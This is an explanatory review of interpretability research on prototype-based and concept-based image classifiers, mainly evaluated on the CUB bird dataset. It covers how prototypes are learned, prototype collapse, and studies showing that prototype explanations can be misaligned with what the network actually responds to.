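# Prototypes and labelled concepts: finding out what a classifier's latent concepts mean

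## Background: embeddings, concepts, prototypes and the question of meaning

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labelled examples rather than set by a programmer. Such a network can identify hundreds of species without showing which features of the picture it used. To find out, researchers look at the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer and try to attach descriptions to them, such as "striped wing" or "hooked beak". These descriptions are easy to attach but much harder to verify.

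### From photograph to embedding to class

A classifier labels a photograph in two steps. Suppose the photograph shows a western grebe, a black-and-white water bird with a long neck, a red eye and a thin yellowish bill, swimming on a lake. An encoder $f$ first turns the pixels $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, called the *embedding* (or latent representation). A second, usually much smaller function then turns the embedding into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In the simplest case, the score for class $y$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, $w_y \cdot z + b_y$, with one weight for each number in the embedding.

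Many encoders first produce a grid of such lists. ResNet-50, a widely used network, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, then averages the cells into a single list of 2,048 numbers. Each coordinate of that list is a *latent dimension*. One dimension might be high for the grebe and near zero for a sparrow, but training does not assign it a name.

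A *class label* gives an example's class, such as the species "western grebe", and is the only annotation an ordinary classifier needs. A *concept* is a property that people have a word for and can judge present or absent, such as "red eye" or "white belly". A *concept label* records that judgement for one training example. A *latent concept* is a dimension, direction or region of the embedding space that somebody takes to stand for a concept, whether or not they are right.

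Some classifiers add *prototypes*, which are learned points $p_1, \dots, p_K$ in the embedding space. The network computes a similarity $s_k = S(z, p_k)$ between the new image's embedding $z$ and each prototype, and derives the class scores from those similarities. In older usage a prototype is an actual example that represents a group well, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) still defines it that way. In a neural network it is a vector, which nobody can look at directly. Comparing an image with this vector does not explain anything by itself. If $z$ and $p$ both have length one, then $\|z - p\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z \cdot p$, so the distance to a prototype carries the same information as a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging by Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), accordingly holds that a prototype model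 is no more interpretable than a linear classifier until its designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them.

### CUB, the birds behind most of the experiments

Most experiments on these questions use one dataset, known as CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and described it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered 28 questions about each bird, such as its belly colour and bill shape. The answers yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. Caltech warns that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, the collection on which most encoders are first trained, so a network may already have seen some of the test images.

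The usual version has 112 concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) produced it for *Concept Bottleneck Models*, because they needed clean concept labels for classifiers that predict named concepts first and then predict the class from those concepts only. The raw labels were noisy. A single worker with no particular knowledge of birds had labelled each photograph, and where one worker saw a red belly, another saw a rufous one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the photographs of a species are marked "white belly", every photograph of that species gets that label. They then dropped every concept that remained in fewer than ten species.

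The resulting concept labels are *class-level*, so all western grebes have identical ones. The swimming grebe would count as white-bellied even though its belly is under water. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the approximation fails for hidden parts and for species whose sexes or ages look different, but judged it mostly true. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the class-level labels agree with the workers' original judgements on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when counting only judgements the workers marked as definite.

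### The grounding problem

Suppose a unit in the network, either a latent dimension or the similarity to a prototype, takes a high value on most photographs of grebes and a low value on photographs of sparrows. It might stand for the long neck, the red eye, the water around the bird, the species as a whole, or some unnamed blend of these. *Grounding* means establishing which human concept, if any, the unit stands for.

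When concepts are correlated, accuracy may not show which one a unit has learned. If two concepts $c$ and $c'$ agree on every image in a collection, any unit that predicts $c$ well on that collection predicts $c'$ equally well. Distinguishing them requires images on which they differ, such as a long-necked bird on dry land or a grebe with its neck behind a reed. Concept labels do not solve this problem. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that a unit trained with the label "has stripes" may still rely on background cues or on textures that tend to accompany stripes.

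Highlighting the relevant pixels may not show which concept a classifier responded to. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car whose pixels are highlighted. The classifier could have responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness.

They also offer a definition of what success would be. Imagine a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene and leaves the others alone: one for neck length, one for eye colour, one for the amount of water. A person turns the knobs and watches the network's units. If $G_i$ are the properties and $M_j$ the units, the representation is *aligned* when each unit that is supposed to be readable has the form

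$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one nameable property and $N_j$ is independent noise. Two conditions come with this. As long as property $\pi(j)$ stays fixed, $M_j$ must not move, whatever happens to the other properties. And $M_j$ must, on average, consistently rise or consistently fall as its own property increases. The second condition is easy to overlook. A unit that was high for short necks, low for medium ones and high again for long ones would depend on neck length alone, and a person watching it would still struggle to say what it meant.

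Researchers can't directly adjust individual properties of a real photograph. Instead, they blur or edit part of the picture, or use computer-generated images in which they can set every property. Both substitutes leave some room for doubt.

A wrong interpretation of a concept does damage when someone acts on it. One of the systems that Koh and colleagues built predicts ten clinical findings from a knee X-ray, including bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. A radiologist can overrule a predicted finding, and the grade changes accordingly. Suppose the "bone spur" unit had learned to detect a text marker on the film instead. Le and colleagues list such markers among the features that medical prototypes pick up in place of disease, and count shortcuts of this kind among the main reasons why models fail at a new hospital. A radiologist who saw no spur would set the value to "absent",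 believing that this removed one piece of evidence. But the rest of the network learned to treat that value as information about the marker, so the grade would change as if the marker were absent.

### Accurate, aligned, understood

Papers on interpretable classifiers often slide between three claims about a unit with the name "white belly":

1. *Accurate*: the unit's value predicts the concept label.
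2. *Aligned*: the unit responds to the belly's being white, and to nothing else.
3. *Understood*: a person who sees the explanation comes away with a correct idea of what the unit responds to.

Accuracy is the easiest property to measure. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues got only 3.1 to 3.4% of concept labels wrong on CUB. But the labels are class-level, so a network that recognises the species could score 100% by looking up the species' list of concepts, without examining the belly or beak. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a network whose outputs reflected only what each photograph shows would match these labels about 82% of the time, and that anything far above this must come from recognising the species. The 82% threshold is inexact, because some of the disagreement is the workers' own error and a perfect observer might do better. Still, it is hard to see how 97% could come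 from visible evidence alone when so many wings and tails are out of sight. Koh and colleagues had noted in a footnote that a network can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the test data share them. Accuracy on the final task is even weaker evidence. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 paper, stresses that a network can do well on the task without detecting its concepts faithfully.

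Testing alignment requires a stand-in for the knobs. Saralajew and colleagues built a network in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and checked where on the bird each score peaked. After training on class-level labels, the peak fell near the correct part in 80% of cases for concepts about the head, but in only 18% for concepts about the body. The network was mostly using the head, which identifies the species, to predict concepts about bellies, wings and tails. Training on the workers' per-image labels changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body, though concepts about tails and legs stayed below 10%.

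They also blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score changed. In a concept embedding model, a variant of the bottleneck that keeps an internal vector for each concept, the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The model's concept accuracy was about 95%, so it would very likely predict a white belly for the swimming grebe, which would match the label.

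Only experiments on people can establish whether they understand an explanation. Poché and colleagues describe the typical mistake, in which a viewer sees two examples that are both red and round and concludes that the model is using redness, when it is using roundness. The explanation can mislead even if the unit is perfectly aligned with "round". Understanding also depends on the audience, and Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

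Asking users whether they understand a model is not enough to establish that they do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants mostly reported that they understood the model's outputs, but there were signs that they and the machine based their decisions on different grounds. Trust is not a reliable measure of understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that an explanation can raise a user's trust without improving their understanding, and that most earlier studies of incorrect explanations had measured trust.

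In a better test, people predict what the model does. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw pictures of a prototype next to a new image with four marked regions. They picked the region where the model locates that prototype, or answered "none of the above". Random guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time. A participant can pass without having a word for the prototype, so the test measures whether the pictures convey a concept, but not which one.

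People may also interpret a set of pictures differently from how researchers expect. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 participants railway scenes that a simulated AI had judged dangerous or safe, with groups of image snippets as the explanation. Some groups kept what matters for danger, a person's position relative to the tracks, but varied what the person was doing. Müller expected participants to recognise this variation as sensible generalisation. Instead, they rated these groups lower than groups that matched the scene exactly, and about the same as groups whose snippets all showed the same wrong action. They did notice when the position relative to the tracks was wrong. The experiment was small and involved no real network, but it suggests that a varied set of examples, which a researcher would take as the sign of a general concept, can look like a mistake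 to other people.

### Two ways to get a nameable unit

There are two main ways to get named units, and they differ in when the units are named. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann et al., 2022) distinguishes concepts that people specify explicitly from prototypes that the network derives implicitly.

On the prototype route, training uses only class labels, and somebody later names each prototype by looking at what it matches. This saves labelling effort and may turn up features that nobody thought to list, but it may also turn up nothing that can be named. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind, on CUB, five of its ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck, and participants in their user study did not find many of the learned prototypes useful.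 In a medical test of ProtoPNet from *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found about 88% of the prototypes for malignant cases good, but only 50% of those for benign cases acceptable. This is one person's opinion, but the explanations are meant for people like radiologists.

The other approach supplies concept labels and trains one unit to predict each concept, so every unit has a name from the start. But someone has to know in advance which concepts matter and then pay for the labels. For CUB, 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs require about 330,000 answers. The name also describes what the designers trained the unit to detect, which may not be what it detects, as the grebe's belly shows.

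Prototype models also differ in what they show the user, and Le and colleagues classify them on that basis. A model that discards its prototypes after training offers no prototype-based explanation. A model that uses its prototypes to predict but never shows them to the user gives an *implicit* explanation. It might, for example, compare the new photograph with the average embedding of all training grebes, which is just a list of numbers. A *case-based* model shows a whole training example, here another photograph of a grebe. A *part-based* model shows a region, perhaps a crop of a grebe's neck, and marks the matching region in the new image.

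These categories describe the format of an explanation, not whether it is true. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in depth, 26 offer part-based or case-based explanations, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to what the model computes. The 101 papers were chosen largely for new methods, so these counts don't represent routine practice.

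## How a prototype network learns its prototypes and attaches pictures to them

A prototype is a list of numbers, so a network that explains its decisions with prototypes needs a way to show them as pictures. Researchers first used a second network to draw the pictures, and later cropped them from training photographs.

### Pictures drawn by a decoder

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder, in which an encoder $f$ compresses an image into an embedding and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Each prototype stands for a whole image and lies in the same space as the embeddings, so the decoder can turn it into an image too. To classify a new image, the network computes the squared distance from its embedding to every prototype, then scores each class with a weighted sum of those distances.

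Training minimises the classification error, the reconstruction error and two further terms:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2.$$

$R_1$ is small when every prototype lies close to some training image, and $R_2$ is small when every training image lies close to some prototype. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images without $R_1$, and some of them were very similar to each other without $R_2$.

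On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 15 prototypes were enough for 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network. Most of the decoded prototypes are legible digits and count towards the digit they resemble. One looks like a 2, but its weights tie it more strongly to 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than to 2 (−2.69). The weights are negative because distance from a prototype should count against a class. Li and colleagues point out that the figure would look like a 7 if its tail were covered, and like an 8 if a line joined two of its ends. Their explanation is plausible, but anyone who saw only the picture would have called this the "2" prototype.

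Another of their networks classified computer-generated cars by viewing angle, and all eleven decoded prototypes had the same average colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat colour as irrelevant to the angle. That may be right, but $R_2$ also draws each prototype towards the middle of the embeddings around it, and the middle of many differently coloured cars might decode to an average colour even if the embedding encoded colour accurately.

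*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it is trained on natural images. In Li's experiment on pictures of clothing, the decoded prototypes kept the outlines of the garments but lost stripes, collars and texture, which suggests one reason for the failure. An outline is enough to tell a shirt from a boot, but not to tell apart two bird species that differ only in a stripe.

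### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

Chen and colleagues' network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder, and its prototypes stand for parts of images. Its encoder turns a cropped photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, or 2,000 in all.

For every prototype, the network measures the distance $d$ to each of the 49 patch vectors and converts it into a similarity:

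$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores about 9.2, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The network then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which is called max pooling. A prototype's score therefore depends only on its best match anywhere in the picture.

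Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow as an example. A prototype for that species' head scores 3.954, and a prototype for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31 between each prototype and the closest patch of the photograph, since $\log(1.02/0.0201) \approx 3.9$ and $\log(1.31/0.3101) \approx 1.4$.

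The last layer turns similarities into class scores. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. These two prototypes would contribute $3.954 - 0.5 \times 1.447 \approx 3.23$ to the clay-coloured sparrow's score and $1.447 - 0.5 \times 3.954 \approx -0.53$ to Brewer's sparrow's. The other 1,998 prototypes contribute in the same way, and the network predicts the species with the highest total.

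Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the encoder put one patch at a squared distance of 0.02 from a prototype and another at 0.31. On cropped CUB images, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same encoder without prototypes, and with two of the six encoders it was higher.

### How training places the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the last-layer weights stay fixed while the encoder and the prototypes change together to minimise

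$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The other two terms are the cluster and separation costs. If $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to the species of image $i$, and $z$ runs over the image's patch vectors, then

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z - p_j\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z - p_j\|^2.$$

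The cluster cost falls when each image has a patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost falls when all of the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. Because the cluster cost takes the minimum distance over both patches and prototypes, one patch near one prototype is enough to make it low. It does not require the ten prototypes of a species to match ten different parts of the bird.

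The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of its species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \|z - p_j\|,$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains all such patches. From then on, the prototype is identical to the encoding of one cell in one real photograph, and the network can borrow its picture from there. To cut the picture out, Chen and colleagues run the photograph through the network, enlarge the prototype's 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the image, and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5% of values. Whether the rectangle shows what the prototype responds to is a separate question.

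The third stage adjusts only the last layer. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights between each prototype and the species it does not belong to. The penalty pushes these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues added it because they wanted fewer explanations of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

### What the projection theorem guarantees

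Moving the prototypes could in principle spoil the classifier, so Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Their theorem applies to an image that the network classified correctly before projection. It assumes that projection moves each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from the image's closest patch, that this patch remains the closest, and that the correct species' prototypes were not too far from the image to begin with. Every class must have the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with weights of 1 to its own class and 0 to the others. Then the correct class's score can fall by at most

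$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and any other class's score can rise by at most the same amount. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. If the winning class was ahead by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$, the prediction does not change.

This guarantee is weak. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of $\delta$, so the theorem covers only images on which the winning class leads by about 14 points or more. For comparison, a red-bellied woodpecker's head and wing contributed 6.499 and 4.392 points in one of the paper's examples. The first projection also takes place with weights of −0.5 that the theorem requires to be 0. Even so, projection seems to do little harm. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021)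 projected the prototypes of a related network, and its accuracy on CUB went from 85.9% to 85.5% with one encoder and from 81.2% to 81.5% with another.

The theorem is about scores and doesn't show what a prototype means. It would hold just as well for a prototype that projection had placed on a patch of lake. Rymarczyk and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own network, that it remains uncertain which attributes a prototype represents even after projection.

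### Where human meaning could enter

The only label ProtoPNet uses is the species. An image's species label determines which prototypes the cluster cost pulls towards its patches and which ones the separation cost pushes away. Species labels also determine which patches each prototype can be projected onto and which last-layer weights start at 1. The photographs are cropped to a box that people drew around the bird, but the box doesn't mark the wings or belly. People could add more knowledge about birds at several points. The cluster cost could pull a prototype towards patches that people had marked "striped wing", projection could be limited to such patches, or someone could inspect the finished pictures and discard those that match no concept. Some later networks do train prototypes with concept labels.

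Even the removal of bad prototypes relies on species labels. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype usually corresponds to background when its nearest training patches come from many species, and they prune such prototypes automatically. But a prototype for "white belly" would also have nearest patches from many species, so this rule could remove it too.

The separation cost actively discourages prototypes from matching ordinary concepts. If a grebe prototype responded to white bellies in general, it would score highly on every other white-bellied species, and both the separation cost and the classification error would rise. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted each prototype to be characteristic of one class. But each of the 112 concepts in the usual version of CUB belongs to at least ten species, so a ProtoPNet prototype that matched one perfectly would incur a penalty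 on images of at least nine other species. Training favours combinations of features found in only one species, such as a black cap directly above a red eye, and most such combinations have no name.

### Sharing prototypes between species

One response is to let species share prototypes. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after a ProtoPNet has finished training. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, which can lead to explanations based on absence. For example, it might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that this description fits many other species.

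ProtoPool has a common pool of 202 prototypes for CUB instead of about 2,000. Each species has ten slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool. Training concentrates nearly all of the distribution's weight on one prototype, while an extra penalty keeps two slots of the same species from ending up with the same one. Projection then finds the nearest patch among images of all the species that use the prototype. ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to a prototype's maximum similarity minus its average across the image, so a prototype that matches every part of the image scores low. With the ResNet-34 encoder, it reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB, against 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes.

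A shared prototype can at least correspond to a shared concept. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes, all concerning yellow feathers. The researchers named the prototypes after training, using CUB's attribute labels. They discarded attributes that few annotators had chosen or that appeared on few images of the species, checked whether a prototype's five nearest patches showed the same body part, and picked the attributes that described those patches. But five patches that all show yellow feathers may have other things in common.

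Species also share backgrounds. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained several prototype networks under the same conditions and found that ProtoPool's highlighted regions on CUB overlapped the background more than those of any other network they tested. ProtoPool also had the lowest accuracy, at 67.3% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet. They warn that their set-up differs from the training procedures in the original papers, so this may have affected the ranking. But their explanation, that foliage and water recur across species and so suit shared prototypes, makes sense.

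Schlinge and colleagues got the best results, including 74.0% accuracy, from PIPNet, which has no separate prototype vectors. Each of the encoder's 2,048 latent dimensions serves as a prototype, and the dimensions compete for every patch. PIPNet makes two copies of each training image, altering things like colour and framing, and trains the network to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The designers choose which alterations should make no difference, so the training involves a little human judgement. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIPNet's prototypes represent distinct semantic properties. Their measurements show that the prototypes respond in different places and withstand small disturbances, which is compatible with that conclusion but does not identify any of the properties.

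### Prototypes that collapse onto one another

Sharing prototypes reduces repetition between species. Prototypes can also repeat within a species, which researchers call *prototype collapse*. For example, five of the ten western grebe prototypes showed the neck.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, devised a way to measure how much a species' prototypes overlap. They draw a box of fixed size around the point where each prototype responds most strongly, calculate the average overlap between the boxes, and subtract it from 100%. A ProtoPNet with five prototypes per species, built on a modern encoder, scored 12%, meaning its five boxes almost coincided. The same network identified 88% of the birds correctly, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy.

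Two papers explain the cause differently. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, blame neural collapse, a tendency late in a classifier's training for all embeddings of a class to move towards a single point. If all patches of a grebe have nearly the same vector, all grebe prototypes end up near that vector too. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) studies networks that train without labels and places the problem early in training, when the encoder and the prototypes change together and redundant prototypes offer a shortcut. It adds that prototypes that coincide receive identical updates, so they can't separate again. The two accounts concern different kinds of network and could both be right. ProtoPNet also trains its encoder and prototypes jointly, and its cluster cost, as noted, is satisfied by one good prototype per image.

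Jia and colleagues propose preventing collapse by requiring the prototypes of each class to have length one and to be at right angles to one another, so that no two can coincide. In matrix form, $U^\top U = I$, where the columns of $U$ are the prototypes. The similarity of a patch $f$ to a prototype $u$ is then the squared projection $(u^\top f)^2$. On CUB, dropping the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%, and lowered a score for how reliably each prototype matches the same body part from 76.8 to 65.0.

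Right angles do not determine what the prototypes mean, however. Suppose $h$ responds to heads and $w$ to wings. The mixtures $(h+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h-w)/\sqrt{2}$ are also at right angles and of length one, and for every patch

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big((h+w)^\top f\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big((h-w)^\top f\big)^2 = (h^\top f)^2 + (w^\top f)^2.$$

A classifier that used only this total would do just as well with two uninterpretable blends as with a head prototype and a wing prototype. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which the learned weights on their prototypes only partly remove. They therefore penalise prototypes that respond all over the image and prototypes of the same class that respond in the same places. These penalties favour compact, separate regions, which is a reasonable guess about what parts look like, but they do not favour "striped wing" over any other property of the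 same region.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes its prototypes in advance and trains the encoder to fit them. Each class has five latent dimensions of its own, and the axes of those dimensions are its prototypes, so all prototypes are at right angles from the start. At each location in the image, the dimensions of all classes share a fixed total of activation, so a patch that strongly activates one prototype can activate the others only weakly. The picture for a prototype is the patch where its dimension peaks, and no projection step is needed. OPAL reached 85.6% on CUB, compared with 84.2% for the same encoder without prototypes.

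When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition but kept the fixed axes, accuracy fell to 82.0% and the prototypes became more redundant. So two prototypes can be at right angles in the embedding space and still respond to the same spot on the bird. OPAL also returns to separate prototypes for every class, which its designers list as a limitation. If two species have white bellies, the network must learn the belly twice, and it doesn't record that both are the same concept.

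### Prototypes from pretrained features

Zhu and colleagues removed the prototypes from the joint training. They started from DINO and DINOv2, vision transformers trained on large image collections without labels. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, taking the other patches into account. Earlier research had found that the patch vectors from DINO and DINOv2 already group by object part.

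The method keeps the encoder frozen and uses only the species labels. It discards background patches and sorts the remaining patches of each species into, for example, five clusters. Each prototype is the average of its cluster. Once the prototypes are fixed, the method adds trainable layers to the encoder, and these layers adapt to the prototypes. The resulting network scored 94% for distinctness, compared with 12% for ProtoPNet, and its accuracy was 91%. Before the encoder was adapted, the clusters alone classified 78% of the birds correctly, so much of the part structure must have come from the pretraining.

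A better encoder alone was not enough. ProtoPNet used the same DINOv2 features but scored only 1.3% for landing on the same body part across images, while the clustered prototypes scored 66%. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, ProtoPNet's strongest responses mostly fall outside the bird. They designed the rival method, but they used the official code for the comparison.

The clusters are also partly arbitrary, because the method gives each one about the same number of patches to stop any single cluster from absorbing them all. A grebe's eye covers far fewer patches than its flank, so a cluster that began with eyes would also have to include much of the head.

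## Does the picture show what the prototype responds to?

ProtoPNet's pictures are crops from real photographs, but viewers can still misjudge what a prototype responds to. The network may score two patches as similar when a person sees no resemblance. Pixels outside the highlighted box may affect the score. And every patch of a bird has a colour, a texture and a shape, so even an accurate box doesn't show which of these the prototype responds to.

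### Patches that only the network finds similar

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only if the network's measure of similarity matches the viewer's judgement. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) proposed that ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar if and only if a person would. They then tried to make it rate different-looking patches as similar and similar-looking patches as different.

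To get a match that no person would accept, they took a correctly classified photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, such as one that matched the bird's head. They then altered the pixels so that the prototype would match the stomach instead. If $g(i)$ is the prototype's similarity at grid cell $i$, $S$ is the set of cells that matched at first and $T$ is the set of target cells, the alterations maximise

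$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} g(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} g(i).$$

Each pixel could change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still predicted the right species, but it now located the head prototype on the stomach. On 200 test photographs, Hoffmann and colleagues moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

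These figures are weaker evidence about prototypes than they seem, because neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to crafted noise. When Hoffmann and colleagues designed the noise to change the species label instead, the same networks got every test image wrong. The experiment does show that a prediction can stay correct while its explanation becomes nonsensical. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images with such noise, cut the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with the smaller encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the larger one.

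Their other experiment involves no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all photographs of those species as JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. JPEG compression leaves traces that people barely notice. The resulting ProtoPNet, built on ResNet-18, classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. If its accuracy on the other 100 species stayed near 80%, it must have recognised only about one in ten photographs of the species it had learned from compressed files.

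So the network had learned to treat compression as evidence about the species, but its explanations did not show this. The pictures showed parts of birds, with high similarity scores on the compressed photographs. The scores dropped sharply on the originals, which look nearly the same to a person. Some scores dropped by a larger proportion than others, and the strongest prototypes for one version were often not the strongest for the other.

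Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this problem more easily, by compressing training images at random, regardless of species. ResNet-18 then reached 74.7% accuracy on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The similarity scores became much steadier, though some erratic changes remained.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They think people can easily spot a bad match between birds, and worry more about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn something new from the network. They suspect the noise in MRI and ultrasound scans would have similar effects, but they tested only birds and only ProtoPNet.

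Everyday edits such as cropping and rotation can also change which prototypes a photograph matches. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, and two of the three closest ProtoPNet prototypes then belonged to other species. After they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest prototypes showed background from another species' photograph. Neither edit changed the path ProtoTree followed through its decision tree. The researchers suggest that because ProtoTree has far fewer prototypes, they may lie further apart in the embedding space, so a small edit is less likely to change which prototype a patch is closest to.

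Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, offer a more basic reason for the mismatch. A classifier only has to place an image closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, so the image can still be far from that prototype and look unlike it. They trained TesNet, a network that keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another, on seven groups of cats, dogs and other canines with only one prototype per group. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

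### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet draws the box by enlarging its 7-by-7 map of similarities, as if each cell summarised the 32-by-32-pixel square beneath it. But every layer of the encoder mixes information from neighbouring positions, so by the last layer a cell's vector may depend on pixels far outside its square.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each test photograph in CUB, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of its similarity values. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the rectangle that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the box contained everything that mattered, no such change would have any effect. They measured the effect in three ways,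 averaged over all photographs:

- *Location change* is $1 - \dfrac{|b \cap b'|}{|b \cup b'|}$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the boxes before and after the alteration. It is 0 if the box stays put and 1 if the two boxes do not overlap.
- *Activation change* is $\dfrac{g - g'}{g}$, the fraction of the prototype's score that disappears.
- *Rank change* is the number of additional prototypes from other species that now score higher than the chosen one.

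For ProtoPNet, the location change was 24.0% and the activation change 23.7%. Nearly a quarter of the strongest prototype's score could therefore disappear without any change to the part of the image the user would be looking at. On average, 13.5 more prototypes from other species overtook it, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. Because the search looks for the most harmful alteration, these numbers measure how much pixels outside that part can matter. Those pixels may well matter less in an unaltered photograph.

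Sacha and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first adds a training penalty on the difference between two similarity maps, $\|s - \bar{s}\|_2$, one computed from the whole photograph and the other with everything outside the prototype's strongest region blanked out. The second covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network cannot rely on any one region being visible. The table gives the results for four networks, before and after the version of the remedy that worked best for each.

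| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 |
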